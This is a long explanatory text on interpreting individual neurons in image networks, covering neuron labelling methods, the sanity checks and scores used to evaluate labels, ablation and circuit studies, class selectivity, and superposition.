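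The detectors also depended on the task a network was trained on. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors, as one would expect, since its input had no colour. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network on scenes, 139 of the 256 channels in its last convolutional layer kept their labels. Another channel went from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. A neuron's label may therefore be wrong after further training.

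### From single words to formulas

Network Dissection labels each neuron with one word. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) keeps that method's masks, threshold and IoU, but lets a label combine several concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Suppose a neuron fires on 100 pixels, half on cats and half on cars, and cats and cars each cover 200 pixels, with no overlap. The IoU for "cat" is 50/(100 + 200 − 50), or 0.2. For "cat OR car" it is 100/400, or 0.25, so the combined label describes the neuron better.

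There are too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas used beam search, which starts with the ten best single concepts, extends each with one more concept, keeps the ten best results, and repeats. They applied this to the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. The average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Beam search can miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points this out and proposes a search that is guaranteed to find it.

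The formulas corrected some misleading labels. Network Dissection labeled one channel a "bullring" detector, with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula reached 0.17 by adding pitches, baseball fields, and tennis, badminton and volleyball courts, and excluding football fields. The channel apparently responded to sports grounds in general. Another formula was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The NOT only narrows the description of where the neuron fires, and doesn't mean that blue suppresses it.

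Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 randomly chosen channels and their formulas, and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. Telling the two groups apart took human judgement, because a formula can look like a random list even when the neuron has a simple function. One channel's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", but the pictures showed that it was detecting vertical rails, for which Broden has no word.

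The improvement in IoU is also less impressive than it sounds. The best long formula can never score lower than the best short one, because the short formulas are still available. At an average IoU of 0.099, most of the pixels in the two masks still don't overlap. Mu and Andreas suggest noise, mistakes by the neurons and missing concepts as possible reasons.

### Doing without masks

Drawing masks takes a lot of work, and it restricts the labels to concepts that someone thought of in advance. *CoSy* (2024) notes that formulas have the same limitation and are mainly suitable for convolutional networks. Two methods from 2022 and 2023 need no masks.

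MILAN uses a captioning network trained on people's descriptions of what neurons respond to. The network takes the 15 pictures that activate a neuron most and generates a phrase describing the neuron. CLIP-Dissect instead uses CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with text. CLIP turns a picture or a phrase into a list of numbers, and the lists are similar if the picture and phrase match. CLIP-Dissect can therefore compare any set of words with a neuron's top 100 or so pictures, without needing labels for the pictures.

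Both methods widen the vocabulary for describing neurons, but they use only the strongest activations. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, estimated how much this leaves out. They switched off the channels of a ResNet-50 one at a time and found that the 15 ImageNet photographs that most activated a channel accounted for an average of only 0.26% of its effect on the network's results. The top 100 accounted for 1.5%, and the top tenth for 31%.

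One response is to describe several ranges of activation separately, as La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, do with logical formulas. Oikarinen and Weng object that this takes about 15 concepts per neuron, combined in complicated ways. They prefer a weighted sum:

s(x) = Σ_i w_i · P(c_i | x),

where P(c_i | x) is the probability that concept c_i is present in picture x, w_i is its weight, and s(x) is the predicted activation. With the description "2 × pet + 1 × dog", a clear photograph of a dog gives 3, a cat gives 2 and a car gives 0. A logical formula can't express this difference between dogs and cats, because it only predicts whether the neuron fires.

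The probabilities can come from existing labels or from SigLIP, a newer model similar to CLIP. The software then finds up to ten concepts and weights that best predict the neuron's activations. One ResNet-50 channel responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. Methods that use only the pictures that activate a neuron most missed the dog-like animals.

### Predicting activations from a label

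A description that covers a neuron's whole range should let us predict its activation for a new picture. Oikarinen and Weng tested this on 10,000 ImageNet photographs they had set aside. A second SigLIP model used only the description to predict an activation for each photograph, which is called simulation. They first measured the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Then they replaced the real activations in the network with the predicted ones and measured how much this changed its results. On this second score, 1 means a perfect replacement, and 0 means no better than always using the neuron's average activation.

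| Description | Correlation | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.017 |
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.014 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.187 | 0.022 |
| Weighted sum, dataset labels | 0.292 | 0.043 |
| Weighted sum, SigLIP | 0.377 | 0.073 |

The weighted sums did best, but none of the descriptions did well. A correlation of 0.377 accounts for about 14% of the variation in a neuron's activation, and 0.187 for under 4%. The last row may also have benefited from using SigLIP for both description and prediction, though it still led when Oikarinen and Weng made the predictions with a different kind of model. They believe much of the remaining problem lies in the neurons, which often have no simple description. The descriptions and the predicting model could also be at fault, and these scores don't show how much each of the three contributes.

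### Scores that miss a bad label

Simulation is demanding, so papers often use easier tests. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that many of these tests can give a high score to a label that is much too narrow or too broad. In its hypothetical example, a neuron fires on pictures of two dogs and a cat, all pets, but not on pictures of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is the share of pictures that activate the neuron which also match the label. Precision is the share of pictures that match the label which also activate the neuron.

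| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the right label is "pet", "animal" scores just as well on recall, and "dog" and "cat" score just as well on precision. Only IoU is highest for "pet" alone. But the most common way to check a label is to show people a neuron's top pictures and ask whether the label fits, which measures only recall. By this test, "dog" would be a perfect label for the neuron that fires only on dogs' ears. Bau and colleagues checked labels this way with online workers, so some of the 71% of last-layer labels that the workers accepted could be too broad.

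Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two sanity checks, inspired by those Adebayo and colleagues devised for saliency maps. The Missing Labels Test randomly removes half of a concept's labels, which makes the concept too narrow, and the Extra Labels Test makes it too broad. A reliable score should fall in both tests.

Two popular scores can barely change even when half of a concept's labels are missing. The mean activation difference (MAD) is the neuron's average activation on pictures with the concept minus its average on the rest. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random picture with the concept activates the neuron more than a random picture without it, counting ties as half. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 pictures show pets, and a neuron outputs 1 for those and 0 for the others. With the right labels, IoU, MAD and AUC are all 1. If we remove five of the ten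 labels, IoU drops to 0.5, but MAD only falls to 1 − 5/995, or 0.995, and AUC to about 0.997, because the five unlabeled pet pictures are grouped with 990 others.

Of the 18 scores that Oikarinen and colleagues examined, five passed both tests: IoU, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall) and AUPRC (which summarizes precision and recall over all thresholds). Recall, MAD and AUC were among those that failed. Evaluating labels on a mixture of top pictures and random ones, a common shortcut, also failed. If the top pictures all show dogs and hardly any of the random ones show pets, the labels "dog" and "pet" score about the same.

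Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing both tests doesn't make a score sufficient. It must also be computed on good data. They recommend evaluating a label on different pictures from those used to find it, because a search through thousands of words will find some that fit one set of pictures by chance.

### Proposing a label, then testing it

Many newer methods test a label by generating pictures of what it describes. If a neuron detects steam trains, a generated picture of a steam train should activate it. The MAIA agent, from 2024, uses a vision-language model to do this kind of work. The model plans experiments, using tools to find the pictures that activate a neuron most, generate new ones and edit existing ones.

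Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, argue that such agents are complex and hard to follow, and use a simpler loop. It starts with a scoreboard of ten ImageNet classes, half of them chosen because they activate the neuron strongly. In each round, a small language model reads the scoreboard and suggests a new concept, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a more general concept that covers the best ones. For one neuron, the loop started with "pool table" and "dumbbell" and found "weightlifting", which scored higher. On average, a quarter of the final labels were the language model's suggestions rather than ImageNet classes.

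On the *CoSy* benchmark, which also uses generated pictures, LINE's labels had an average AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect. But AUC fails the sanity checks, as Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge. A generated dog would activate the pet neuron more than nearly any random photograph, so the label "dog" would get an almost perfect score. LINE and the benchmark also used the same image generator. LINE's scores dropped when it used a different generator, though they stayed above those of the other methods.

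Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore also measured the correlation between activations and labels over ordinary photographs. LINE again scored highest, but its average correlation was only about 0.05, compared with 0.02 for CLIP-Dissect. Oikarinen and Weng got higher correlations for CLIP-Dissect with a differently calibrated simulation, so the two papers' figures aren't directly comparable. The gap between 0.95 and 0.05 arises because pictures of the concept reliably activate the neuron, but the concept explains very little of how the neuron's activation varies over other images.

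In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) leave some neurons without a label, whereas most methods pick the best available description even when a neuron has no clear function. They first skip neurons whose strongest activations don't stand out enough from their typical ones. For each remaining neuron, they take the pictures that activate it most, crop them to the most active region, group the crops, and use CLIP to suggest concepts for each group. They then generate pictures of each concept and count how many activate the neuron more than 99% of ordinary photographs do. For one ResNet-18 neuron, "curly dense coat" passed, with 98% of its pictures reaching that level, compared with 26% for "small round beards".

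For a ResNet-50, the average was 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect. Nearly half of that gap comes from the checking. Ji and colleagues discard the labels with below-average results and then recalculate the average, which is bound to raise it. Without this step, their method scored 73%. Discarding bad labels is useful to someone who wants only reliable ones, but the 86% doesn't account for the neurons left without a label. Since the test measures a form of precision, it still can't detect a label that is too narrow.

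*Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to 205 biological neurons in V4, a middle stage of the macaque visual system. For each neuron, a language model described the pictures that should excite it most and those that should excite it least, and an image generator made new pictures from both descriptions. A computer model of each neuron predicted that the exciting pictures would push 96% of the neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, and that the suppressing pictures would push 98% below the 5th. The result still needs confirmation in animals, because these are predictions from the same model that chose the original pictures. It does show that words can describe what lowers a neuron's activity, which labels for artificial neurons usually leave out.

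### Steering, and labels that describe the surroundings

Top pictures can also lead to a wrong label when different things appear together in them, as with the channel that Zeiler and Fergus traced to background grass. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, try to avoid this by using no photographs. They work with models that combine an image network with a language model, such as Google's Gemma 3. They give the model a blank white picture, turn up one feature inside the image network, and ask the language model what it sees. Each feature is a combination of neurons learned by a sparse autoencoder, which a later section explains, rather than a single neuron.

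In one case, the top pictures led to the description "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". The description from steering mentioned thin, intertwining branches with dark berries, but no bird. To see how common such errors were, Ferrando and colleagues took the 300 features on which the two methods' IoU scores differed most. Steering often described the background of the pictures accurately. When the top pictures came with a heatmap of the feature's activity, the descriptions from them were about animals instead for more than 40% of these features. Hiding the inactive parts of the pictures reduced this to between 6% and 8%. The 300 features aren't a representative sample, so the figures don't show how often top pictures mislead in general.

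Steering alone did worse on most of the scores that Ferrando and colleagues used. On Gemma 3, its AUC with generated pictures was 0.68, compared with 0.79 for top pictures with heatmaps and 0.84 for both methods together. But this AUC is a poor test for this kind of error, because a picture generated from "bird perched on a branch" contains a branch, so it will activate a branch detector even though the label is mainly about a bird.

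Editing a photograph is a better test because it can remove the bird and leave the branch. Zaigrajew and colleagues did this for a few of LINE's labels. When an image generator removed the volcano from a photograph and kept the rest of the scene, the activation of a "volcano" neuron fell almost to zero. The same happened with a "steam train" neuron. In other cases the generator failed to remove the object or added something new, so it was unclear whether the label or the edit was wrong.

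## Whether a neuron matters to the output

Editing a photograph can show that a "volcano" neuron responds to volcanoes, but not whether the neuron affects the classifier's answer. Three claims about a neuron need separate evidence:

- The neuron responds to a concept, so its activation is reliably different when the concept is in the picture.
- The network uses the neuron, so the output depends on its activation in at least some circumstances.
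- The network needs the neuron, so it does worse without it.

A neuron could fire on every picture of a volcano and still have no effect on the output, if all its outgoing weights were zero. A neuron could also affect the output without being necessary, if another neuron detects volcanoes too. The photographs that activate a neuron most, synthesized pictures and labels are evidence only of what the neuron responds to.

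### Ways to test a neuron's effect

Ablation switches a neuron off. The researcher runs the network on a picture, replaces the neuron's grid of activations with zeros, and runs the later layers with their usual weights. The change in a logit measures the neuron's effect on that picture, and the change in accuracy over thousands of pictures measures its effect on performance.

When testing whether a neuron matters, setting its activation to zero is a choice, like the baseline in Integrated Gradients. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) compared this with fixing each neuron at its average activation. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, using the average hurt performance significantly more. One possible reason is that many neurons output zero most of the time, so their average is a value they rarely take.

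The opposite intervention forces a neuron on. It can show that the neuron is enough to produce an effect, which ablation can't.

Attribution estimates the effect without switching anything on or off. Activation times gradient, which *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* used, has the same trouble with saturation in a hidden layer as it has in the pixels. Two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, Sundararajan and Yan, therefore worked with Kedar Dhamdhere to extend their method to hidden neurons, in a measure called conductance. As the picture changes in a straight line from the baseline to the photograph, the neuron's activation a_j changes too. Its conductance is

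∫₀¹ (∂S_c/∂a_j) · (da_j/dα) dα,

where α is the position along the line and S_c is the logit. At each step, the method multiplies the change in the neuron's activation by the logit's sensitivity to that neuron, then adds up the products. Over a whole layer that all the information passes through, the conductances add up to the difference between the two logits. They still depend on the baseline.

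A researcher can also read the weights between neurons. A neuron's value before ReLU is a weighted sum, so an earlier neuron's activation times the connecting weight is exactly what the earlier neuron added to the sum. This works well for neighbouring layers but is much less informative about a logit ten layers away.

### When two neurons do the same job

These tests can disagree even about a tiny network. Suppose that neurons *a* and *b* both detect snow, and the output is

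min(1, a + b).

On a snowy photograph, both have an activation of 1, so the output is 1.

| Test | *a* | *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in output when we remove this neuron | 0 | 0 |
| Rise in output when we turn on this neuron alone | 1 | 1 |
| Activation times gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Conductance, if both rise together from 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Removing either neuron alone leaves the output unchanged, but removing both drops it to 0. The gradient is zero because the sum is 2, far enough above the cap that small changes to either neuron don't affect the output. Each neuron has a conductance of 1/2 because the output rises only during the first half of the route. The network uses both neurons, but either one would be enough.

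Someone who removed neurons one at a time would find no effect and might conclude that snow detection is irrelevant. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warn against this mistake in *Selectivity considered harmful*. They add that ablation tests a network whose other weights developed with the neuron in place. A large drop in performance therefore doesn't mean that a network trained without such a neuron would do badly.

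### The neurons behind "ski resort"

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed neurons from the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The layer has 512 channels, and they did not retrain the network. For each kind of scene, they used the training photographs to rank the neurons by how much accuracy fell when they removed each one alone. They then used separate photographs to measure the effect of removing groups of neurons.

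The four most important neurons for "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The middle column below gives accuracy at telling ski resorts from all other scenes (chance is 50%). The last column gives accuracy at choosing among all 365 scenes (chance is 0.27%).

| Neurons left in the layer | Ski resort or not | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the top 4 | 64.0% | not given |
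| All except the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The other 492 neurons evidently could not replace the top 20 in recognizing ski resorts, and the top 20 were nearly enough on their own. The pattern held for the other scenes. Removing the 20 most important neurons for a scene lowered average accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points.

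Removing the ski-resort neurons lowered accuracy over all scenes by only 0.7 percentage points, but this average is a poor measure of the damage to any one scene. The test set has the same number of photographs of each of the 365 scenes, so failing on every ski resort could lower overall accuracy by at most 1/365, or 0.27 points. Accuracy on other scenes must therefore have fallen a little too.

The experiment is weaker evidence for the labels, because Bau and colleagues chose the neurons for the damage their removal caused and only then looked at what those neurons detected. Snow and mountains make sense for a ski resort, but people can find a sensible link between many pairs of things. A comparison across neurons gives more systematic support. Neurons that ranked among the top four for many scenes tended to match their labelled concepts more closely than neurons that mattered to one scene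 or none.

Bau and colleagues also studied adversarial examples. In one, an imperceptible change to a photograph of a ski resort made the network classify it as a bedroom. The change lowered the activations of the snow, mountain, house and tree neurons, and raised those of the bed, head and sofa neurons in places where the picture had none of these. Over 1,000 attacked images, the neurons that changed most were those found by ablation to be important to the original class or the false one. This fits the ablation results, but an attack changes many neurons at once, so it can't isolate the effect of any one of them.

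### Removing trees and adding doors

Bau and colleagues ran a more direct test on a network that makes pictures. The generator in a generative adversarial network, or GAN, turns a list of random numbers into an image. It learns to make images that a second network, trained to detect fakes, classifies as real. A "tree" neuron in a generator is one whose activity coincides with trees in the finished image. It can't detect those trees, because it acts before the image exists.

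Bau and colleagues removed the 20 neurons that best matched trees from one layer of a generator trained on photographs of churches. The number of tree pixels across 10,000 generated images fell by 53.3%. The buildings stayed, and the generator filled in walls and windows where trees had hidden them. This experiment is better evidence about labels than the ski-resort experiment, because the researchers labeled the neurons before removing them and the labels predicted the effect.

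It also shows the limits of the labels. Nearly half the tree pixels remained, so other neurons must help to draw trees. In a generator trained on kitchens, one neuron's activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window. Yet the generator often drew large windows when that neuron was inactive, so the neuron isn't necessary for drawing them.

Forcing neurons on can add objects to an image. Bau and colleagues took the 20 neurons that best matched doors and set them to a high activation at one location at a time. Doors appeared easily on buildings, especially where there was already a window, and their size and style suited the building. The same activations almost never produced a door in the sky or on a tree. So the door neurons can add a door only where the rest of the network allows it, a condition that a label such as "door" leaves out.

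In their other 2020 paper, on falsifiable research, Leavitt and Morcos cite earlier work by Bau's group on generators as a good example of a causal test. They point out that a weaker study would only have shown that some neurons are active when windows or people appear.

### Reading an algorithm from the weights

Ablation can show that a neuron affects the output without showing how. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tried to explain how by examining the weights of InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet). They define a "circuit" as a small set of neurons, or combinations of neurons, and the weights that connect them.

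The simplest example is a family of neurons that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, with each neuron preferring a different orientation. These neurons take much of their input from cruder curve detectors in the layer below. A 5 by 5 grid of weights connects each crude detector to each later neuron. If the two prefer the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid lie along a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. The later neuron therefore adds up evidence for pieces of curve along the path the whole curve should follow. Crude detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path, so a curve bending the wrong way lowers the neuron's activation. The same pattern of weights recurs across the family, rotated to match each neuron's orientation.

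In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) spent months checking that these neurons detect curves. Much of the work concerned one neuron, which was active in only 11% of cases. Cammarata sorted more than 800 image crops by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. The groups separated cleanly by activation. Simple drawings of curves raised the curve neurons' activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above the average, and changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference.

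However, tiny changes to a drawn curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations. When Cammarata and colleagues weighted each activation by its size and frequency, crops that Cammarata had labelled as curves or imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of the total. They attribute much of the rest to curves too faint for a person to notice, because multiplying the earlier activations by their weights revealed subtle curves in many of those crops.

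The most demanding check was to build the curve detectors by hand. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), much the same team set the weights of a new network using only their account of the algorithm. The algorithm combines simple edge filters into lines, lines into crude curves, and lines and crude curves into full curves. The artificial neurons responded to drawn curves much as the originals did over a range of radii and orientations. Rohin Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that the new network had about 50,000 parameters and that one of the researchers chose the weights without looking at the original network. The copy was less robust to colours and textures than the original, so the account leaves out some of what the original network learned.

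A working copy is strong evidence about how the network detects curves. The evidence that the network uses its curve neurons comes from the next layer, where detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature take input from them in the way one would expect. This follows the curve neurons' influence one step further towards the output, but doesn't show how much the "labrador" logit would change if they were removed.

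The circuit for cars is less orderly. One neuron in a middle layer detects cars, with weights that make it respond to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, its output spreads over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, rather than feeding into another car detector. Someone who followed only the neurons' labels from layer to layer would therefore miss that the network uses the car neuron. The next section covers this sharing of neurons.

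Olah and colleagues argue that claims about circuits are falsifiable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will do. They concede that such claims cover far less than the behaviour of a whole model. Even for the curve neurons, many small weights remain unexplained.

Similar circuits appear in other network designs. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* traced an upper-half curve detector in a vision transformer back to line detectors and simpler curve detectors, much as in InceptionV1. These detectors were learned combinations of neurons.

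### Finding circuits automatically

Tracing weights by hand is slow, so later work tries to cut a network down to the connections that matter. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) scores the connections behind one chosen feature and removes those that contribute least, which can automatically produce diagrams like the ones for curves. A conference abstract, *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, applies pruning to the output neurons for whole categories and measures how well the resulting circuit can replace the full network. A median of 5% of the connections was enough to keep 85% of the original score, and circuits with about 13% of the connections often scored higher than the full network. The abstract suggests this is because the full network uses inhibition to settle competition between interfering pathways.

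Here too, a circuit can be important to the output without being enough to produce it. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) extracted circuits from CLIP and switched off everything else. The circuit alone did hardly better than a random set of features of the same size. Restoring the most active 3% of the other features recovered about half of the original result, and restoring 4% recovered 98%. With a random set in place of the circuit, the result never recovered, however many of the other features were restored.

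This is the reverse of the two snow neurons. If the output is min(a, b), removing either neuron reduces it to 0, but turning on either one alone does nothing. Someone who tested only whether the CLIP circuit worked alone would have dismissed it as irrelevant.

### Are selective neurons more important?

Researchers usually choose neurons to study because they respond clearly to one thing. If the network relies on other neurons just as much, a tour of the clear ones could give a false picture of how it works. Morcos and colleagues tested this with a measure of class selectivity:

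selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the neuron's average activation for the class that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. A neuron that is equally active for every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. If a neuron averages 3 for Pomeranians and 1 for everything else, its selectivity is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1), or 0.5.

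Researchers removed neurons one at a time from three kinds of network and compared the damage to the network's performance with each neuron's selectivity. In a small network trained on MNIST, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective neurons tended to do less harm. Nearly all of the negative correlation came from the early layers. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, selective neurons were again no more important than others.

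Morcos and colleagues also found that networks that depended heavily on individual neurons tended to do worse on new pictures. Networks trained on shuffled labels, which had to memorize their pictures, lost accuracy faster as neurons were removed than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled pictures, the five that did best on new pictures withstood the removal of neurons better than the five that did worst. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods based on highly selective neurons, including feature visualization, may be misleading.

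Experiments that found little damage from removing a neuron measured it over all classes together. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirmed that removing one neuron hardly changes overall accuracy, but found that it can seriously damage a few classes. In a network with 100 equally common classes, a loss of 30 percentage points on one class lowers the average by only 0.3 points. If each of the other 99 classes gains 0.3 points, the loss almost disappears from the average. Leavitt and Morcos report that such gains occur. The later ski-resort experiment shows the same effect with 20 neurons instead of one.

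*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) likewise found that some neurons matter to most classes, some to particular classes, and some to none. An average over all classes can therefore hide the importance of a neuron that matters only to particular ones.

The reply only partly supports class selectivity as a guide to importance. Leavitt and Morcos note that the class most harmed by removing a neuron is not always the class it favours. This could happen with a neuron that detects snow. If its activation is 1 for ten snowy scenes and 0 for the other 355, its selectivity is about 0.95, almost the maximum. Its favoured class is the scene with slightly more snow than the rest, but removing the neuron may do more harm to another scene that the network has less other evidence for recognising.

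Class selectivity can also be low for neurons that clearly detect one thing. Suppose a curve detector's average activation is 1.2 for clocks and 1 for everything else, because curves are everywhere. Its selectivity is 0.2/2.2, or about 0.09, so by this measure it looks nearly useless for explanation. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure selectivity for features such as curves, and that their results may not extend to it. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Ukita that found the opposite result for orientation, a simple feature. Removing neurons with a strong preference for one orientation did more damage than removing neurons with a weak preference.

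Redundancy complicates the dispute further. According to Leavitt and Morcos, Amjad and colleagues got the same result as Morcos and colleagues when they removed single neurons, but selectivity seemed to help when they removed many together. Two snow neurons would produce this pattern if either could compensate for the loss of the other.

### Training networks to do without selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos avoided ablation by changing how the network learns. Training normally minimizes a loss, which measures how badly the network's probabilities fit the labels. They minimized

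loss − α · (average selectivity),

where the average covers the neurons in all the convolutional layers. A negative α penalizes selective neurons, and a positive α rewards them.

In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, a moderate penalty lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. A stronger penalty lowered selectivity to 0.12 and left accuracy about the same as with no penalty. At a selectivity of 0.35, a neuron is roughly twice as active for the class that activates it most as for the others, and at 0.12 it is only about 1.3 times as active. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, Leavitt and Morcos cut selectivity to about a twentieth of its usual level with a loss of about 2% in accuracy.

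Rewarding selectivity did harm. Accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell significantly at the smallest reward they tried, and dropped to about 25% at the largest.

Selectivity in the penalized networks might have shifted to combinations of neurons, where a penalty on single neurons would not reduce it. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective weighted combinations of neurons. The selectivity of these combinations also fell as the penalty increased, so it had not simply shifted from single neurons to combinations. The exception was the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. Close to the output, some combinations still seem to separate the classes well even when single neurons no longer do.

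The experiment shows that a network can classify pictures well without class-selective neurons, but it can't show that an ordinary network doesn't use the ones it has. The ski-resort classifier learned its snow neuron without any penalty, and ablation showed that the classifier relied on that neuron. The fact that another network could have learned the task differently matters little when explaining this one.

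Selectivity may also matter in ways that final accuracy doesn't measure. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that class selectivity is important for learning during early passes through the training data. It also describes a follow-up by Leavitt and Morcos in which more selectivity made networks more robust to adversarial attacks, and less selectivity made them more robust to natural disturbances such as corrupted images.

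### From a very weak hypothesis to a strong one

Leavitt and Morcos, in their paper on falsifiable research, blame much of this confusion on vague claims. A striking picture of what excites a neuron encourages people to assume that the picture is typical of the neuron, that the neuron is responsible for a distinct part of the task, and that the whole network works the same way. The picture does not establish any of these assumptions. Leavitt and Morcos advise researchers to be more sceptical the more intuitive a result feels.

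They illustrate how to do better with four versions of one hypothesis. The very weak version is that neurons selective for features are the foundation of how networks function. No experiment could refute it, because "foundation" has no clear meaning. The weak version is that if feature selectivity is important, we should find selective neurons. This is testable because we could fail to find them, but finding them would not show that the network uses them. Many demonstrations of single neurons show only that selective neurons exist.

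The average version predicts that if selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, removing selective neurons will lower accuracy. We can test this causal claim by removing those neurons and measuring accuracy, much as Morcos and colleagues did for classes.

If a network needs selectivity in single neurons to classify pictures, removing neurons selective for curves should reduce its accuracy on pictures of round objects, and removing more selective neurons should reduce it more. Alternatively, the network may rely more on combinations of neurons that represent curves together, in which case removing such a combination should reduce accuracy more than removing single neurons.

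The ski-resort experiment partly meets this standard because it measured the damage to recognition of one kind of scene instead of the average across scenes. But its neurons weren't chosen in advance by their labels or compared with combinations of neurons. In the tree experiment, neurons were chosen by label, but the network was an image generator.

Even the strong version would have to account for redundancy, because removing only one of the two snow neurons causes no drop. Removing neurons together as well as one at a time would reveal this redundancy. Comparing single neurons with combinations also requires a way to find the right combinations, because a layer of 512 neurons has an unlimited number of directions, each a different weighted combination of those neurons.

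## Whether the single neuron is the right unit

One neuron in GoogLeNet responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Pictures synthesized to activate it contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, so Olah and colleagues don't think it responds to some subtle property that cats and cars share. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds strongly to several unrelated concepts.

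Researchers found early on that some neurons respond to unrelated things. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), optimizing an image for one neuron in a fully connected layer produced the same blend of a yellow dog and a bathtub regardless of the starting point. Mu and Andreas later judged that 31% of the channels they inspected responded to some unrelated things.

Polysemantic neurons make explanations harder to read. If a neuron that responds to both cats and cars adds 3 to a logit, a reader can't tell from that number whether the network found a cat or a car. Circuits are even harder to read, because when a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections that nobody can examine separately.

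### Three features in two neurons

Olah and colleagues suggested that polysemantic neurons reduce the number of neurons a network needs. When GoogLeNet spreads its car detector's output over dog neurons, it doesn't need a separate neuron for cars in that layer, and later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together. This is called superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions in activation space.

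The activations of two neurons are a pair of numbers, so we can draw them as a point on a sheet of paper. A feature direction is an arrow on that sheet, and when the feature is present, the point moves along the arrow. Two arrows at right angles store two features without any overlap. A third feature fits if all three arrows are 120 degrees apart:

- cat: (1, 0)
- car: (−0.5, 0.87)
- snow: (−0.5, −0.87)

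The numbers in brackets are the activations of neurons 1 and 2 when only that feature is present. They can be negative because the ReLU comes later in this example. Neuron 1 responds to all three features and neuron 2 responds to cars and snow, so both neurons are polysemantic.

To read a feature back, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in the feature's arrow and adds the products. For a picture of a cat, the sum is 1 for "cat" and −0.5 for each of "car" and "snow". The two negative sums are unwanted and are called interference. A ReLU replaces them with zero and leaves the 1 unchanged.

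| Features present | Neurons 1 and 2 | Sums for cat, car, snow | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Car | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Snow | −0.5, −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Cat and car | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

In the last two rows, a cat and a car together come out at half strength, and all three features together cancel out completely. The scheme therefore works only if the features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. If each feature independently appears in 1% of pictures, only about 1% of the pictures with any feature contain more than one, compared with 57% if each feature appears in half of all pictures.

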